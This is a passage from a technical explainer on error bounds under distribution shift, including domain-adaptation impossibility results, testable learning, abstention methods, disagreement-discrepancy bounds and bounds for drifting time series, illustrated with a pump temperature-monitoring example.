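The proof uses the triangle inequality. On the new data, the error of h is at most the error of the ideal joint classifier plus the rate at which the two classifiers disagree. This disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher on the new data than on the old data, where it is at most the sum of the two classifiers' errors.

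For a single temperature threshold, v is 1. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and a δ of 0.05, the sampling term is then 0.19. If v is 50, the term is 1.26, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. The proof also works with half the stated constant, but the term for a v of 50 would still be 0.63.

Nobody can estimate the last term without new labels. Suppose normal and faulty windows used to be equally common, with temperature readings of 60 °C and 70 °C respectively, and the classifier reports a fault above 65 °C. In new windows, the readings are 70 °C and 80 °C, again equally often. The bearing may be overheating, in which case every window is faulty, or a new thermometer may read 10 °C too high.

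| | Every new window faulty | Thermometer 10 °C too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old error | 0% | 0% |
| Half the divergence | 50% | 50% |
| λ | 0% | 50% |
| Bound, without the sampling term | 50% | 100% |
| True new error | 0% | 50% |

The unlabelled readings are identical in both columns, so no calculation on them can determine whether λ is 0% or 50%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds a term like λ across the field's main bounds. Researchers usually assume this term is small.

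### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

A better method can't remove this obstacle. In the cooling-fan example, the same readings precede 61 °C with the old fan and 57 °C with the stronger one, so any forecast made from them is wrong by at least 2 °C in one of the two cases. If the forecast is 61 °C, an error bound computed from the inputs alone must be at least 4 °C to hold for both fans, even when the old fan is still in place.

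Assuming pure covariate shift doesn't solve the problem either. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* with an example that we adapt here to the pump. An old logger records only odd tenths of a degree, such as 59.9 and 60.1, and all its windows are normal. A new logger records only even tenths, and all its windows are faulty. No reading occurs in both sets, so no reading changes its label and the covariate-shift assumption holds. The divergence for threshold classifiers is tiny because the two sets of readings interleave. Yet a classifier trained on the old data predicts no faults and is wrong on every new window.

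"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" proves that covariate shift and similar input distributions are not enough to guarantee that any algorithm succeeds without labels from the new distribution. The same is true of covariate shift and a small λ, which is the lowest combined error that any classifier in the class achieves on the two distributions. The paper also warns that reweighting old examples to match the new inputs can greatly improve the classifier in one task and badly damage it in another, even when the two tasks' training data are indistinguishable.

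Stronger assumptions can make the problem solvable, but Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples required can still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

### Learning with a test for shift

A learner can avoid some of these failures if it may refuse the new data. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the learner labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones. It either rejects the whole new dataset or accepts it and returns a classifier, and it must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

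- **Soundness.** If it accepts, the classifier's error on new data is at most a constant times λ, plus a chosen tolerance ε.
- **Completeness.** If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, it accepts.

The main test compares the moments of the old and new data, which are averages of products of up to k input values. If the moments match, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the old labels and classifies by its sign. The proof requires each classifier in the class to lie between two polynomials of that degree at every possible input, and the average squared gap between the polynomials to be small on the old data. Matching moments keep this gap small on the new data, so the classifier stays close to both polynomials there too.

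The results cover simple classes. A halfspace compares a weighted sum of d inputs with a threshold.

| Classifier | Old inputs | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One halfspace, some threshold fits all labels | Gaussian | d to a power of order log(1/ε) |
| Intersection of k halfspaces | Gaussian, or random ±1 values | d to a power of about k⁶/ε² |
| Decision tree of size s | Random ±1 values | d to a power of order log(s/ε) |

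For two halfspaces and an ε of 0.1, k⁶/ε² is 6,400, so the algorithm is far too slow to run. Klivans and colleagues also prove that some classes take much longer to learn with a test for shift than without one. They show that no algorithm can remove the dependence on λ, so an accepted dataset can still contain concept drift. Completeness is also a weak guarantee, because it permits the learner to reject a harmless change of level.

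*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to numerical predictions, which are closer to forecasting. If the learner accepts, its root mean squared error on new data is at most the lowest error on old data of any network in the class, plus λ, plus ε. The running time is polynomial for bounded inputs and networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. For a general class of deeper networks, it is exponential in roughly n^1.5 · 2^(t−1)/ε, where n is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. With 100 units, a depth of 2 and an ε of 0.1, this quantity is 20,000.

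The method trains its own polynomial-based model, which is competitive with the best network in the class, rather than certifying a forecaster that a plant already uses. It assumes that examples are independent and that outcomes, including the new ones, are limited in size.

### Learning with abstention

Rejecting a whole dataset is wasteful if only some of its windows are unfamiliar. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues let the learner abstain on individual inputs. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

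1. Train a classifier h on the labelled old data.
2. Look for another classifier in the same class that agrees with h on old inputs but often disagrees with it on new ones.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat until no such classifier remains.

If normal training windows have temperatures of at most 62 °C and faulty ones at least 70 °C, thresholds of 63 °C and 69 °C both classify the training windows correctly. They classify a 66 °C window differently, so if many new windows are at 66 °C, Rejectron abstains on them.

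The guarantee limits the rate of abstentions on old data plus the rate of wrong answers on new data. With n old and n new examples, the limit is about √(v/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where v is again the VC dimension. With v = 50 and n = 10,000, the limit is 7%, compared with 0.5% for ordinary learning without a shift. The guarantee holds for any new inputs, but only if some classifier in the class is always right and the labelling rule stays the same.

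The learner may abstain on almost all new data, because its abstention rate there is only guaranteed to be at most the rate on old data plus the total variation distance, which is 0.99 after the bearing's 10 °C jump. The error rate is the share of wrong answers among all new windows, not just the ones the learner answers. If the limit is 7% and the learner answers on only 7% of windows, every answer could be wrong.

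Imperfect labels weaken the guarantee further. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best classifier errs on 1% of both old and new data, the error and abstention rates can't both be below some constant times √0.01, or 10%.

Rejectron relies on a procedure that finds the best-fitting classifier in the class, which can be very slow. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give faster algorithms for several classes, including rules such as "A and B, or C and D". They assume a known type of old input distribution, such as random ±1 values. If the learner may abstain on a share η of old data, its error on new data is at most

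λ_new + (λ_old + best old error)/η + ε

where λ_old and λ_new are the two parts of λ. If all three error rates are 1% and η is 10%, the limit is 21% plus ε. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) connects the two approaches by dividing the inputs into regions and accepting or rejecting each region separately.

### A bound for one trained network

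Rosenfeld and Garg bound the error of a network that someone has already trained. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the network on old data and disagree with it on new data. The bound is

new error ≤ old error + (disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data) + sampling term

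The bound is valid if the critic's gap in disagreement is at least as large as the network's real increase in error. A critic trained to make the network fail should usually meet this condition, because the true labels aren't chosen for that purpose, but unlabelled data can't confirm that it does.

They tested the bound on 11 image datasets against estimates based on the network's confidence. These are the results for networks whose training didn't deliberately make old and new data look alike:

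| Method | Average distance from true error | Shifts where true error was within the stated figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic using all features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic using class scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Same, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% |

The bound is somewhat less accurate than the estimates but far safer, because the estimates were too optimistic for most shifts. The bound overstates error partly because some test sets had only 68 images, and at that size the sampling term alone is at least 18 points. When training did make old and new data look alike, the class-score version held for only 75% of shifts, because such training also makes it harder for the critic to detect the differences it relies on.

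*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) adds that the loss used to train the critic may not produce the largest disagreement, even with unlimited data, so the bound can be too low. *ODD* (2025) extends the bound to changed labels, but this brings back a λ term that requires new labels.

### Dependent and drifting series

Most of these guarantees assume independent examples. *Position* (2026) restates a bound by Kuznetsov and Mohri for dependent series. It divides T readings into m stretches of length a, long enough for the dependence between readings a steps apart to become negligible. With high probability, the expected loss is at most

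average past loss + 2R + M√(ln(a/δ′)/(2m))

Here M is the largest possible loss, R measures how easily the class of models can fit random noise, and δ′ is the allowed failure probability after a deduction for the remaining dependence. For the pump, with an hour-to-hour correlation of 0.9, stretches of 120 hours are long enough, but a year contains only 73 such stretches. For a total failure probability of 5%, the last term therefore adds about 23 percentage points to the bound on a miss rate. The bound requires the series to settle into a stationary distribution, so it doesn't cover a bearing that keeps wearing out.

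Other bounds allow for continuing drift by adding a discrepancy term, which is the largest difference in expected loss between two times for any model in the class. According to *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026), such bounds for independent data are meaningful only if the drift is slow or the discrepancy is small over a recent period. Recent forecasting papers make more specific assumptions. The bound in *Dynamic TMoE* (2026) assumes covariate shift. The bound in *PAMod* (2026) assumes that the mean and scale repeat in a cycle, and it still contains λ.

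*Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) instead assumes a limit on the Wasserstein distance between each past distribution and the next one, and gives older data less weight. If the distribution of inputs and outcomes moves by at most 0.01 °C an hour and L is 1, averaging the loss over the past week raises the bound by up to 0.85 °C. Averaging over the past day raises it by at most 0.13 °C, but an average of 24 dependent readings is much less reliable. Neither figure applies once a technician installs a thermometer that reads 10 °C too high, because the distribution then moves further in one hour than the assumption allows in a month.
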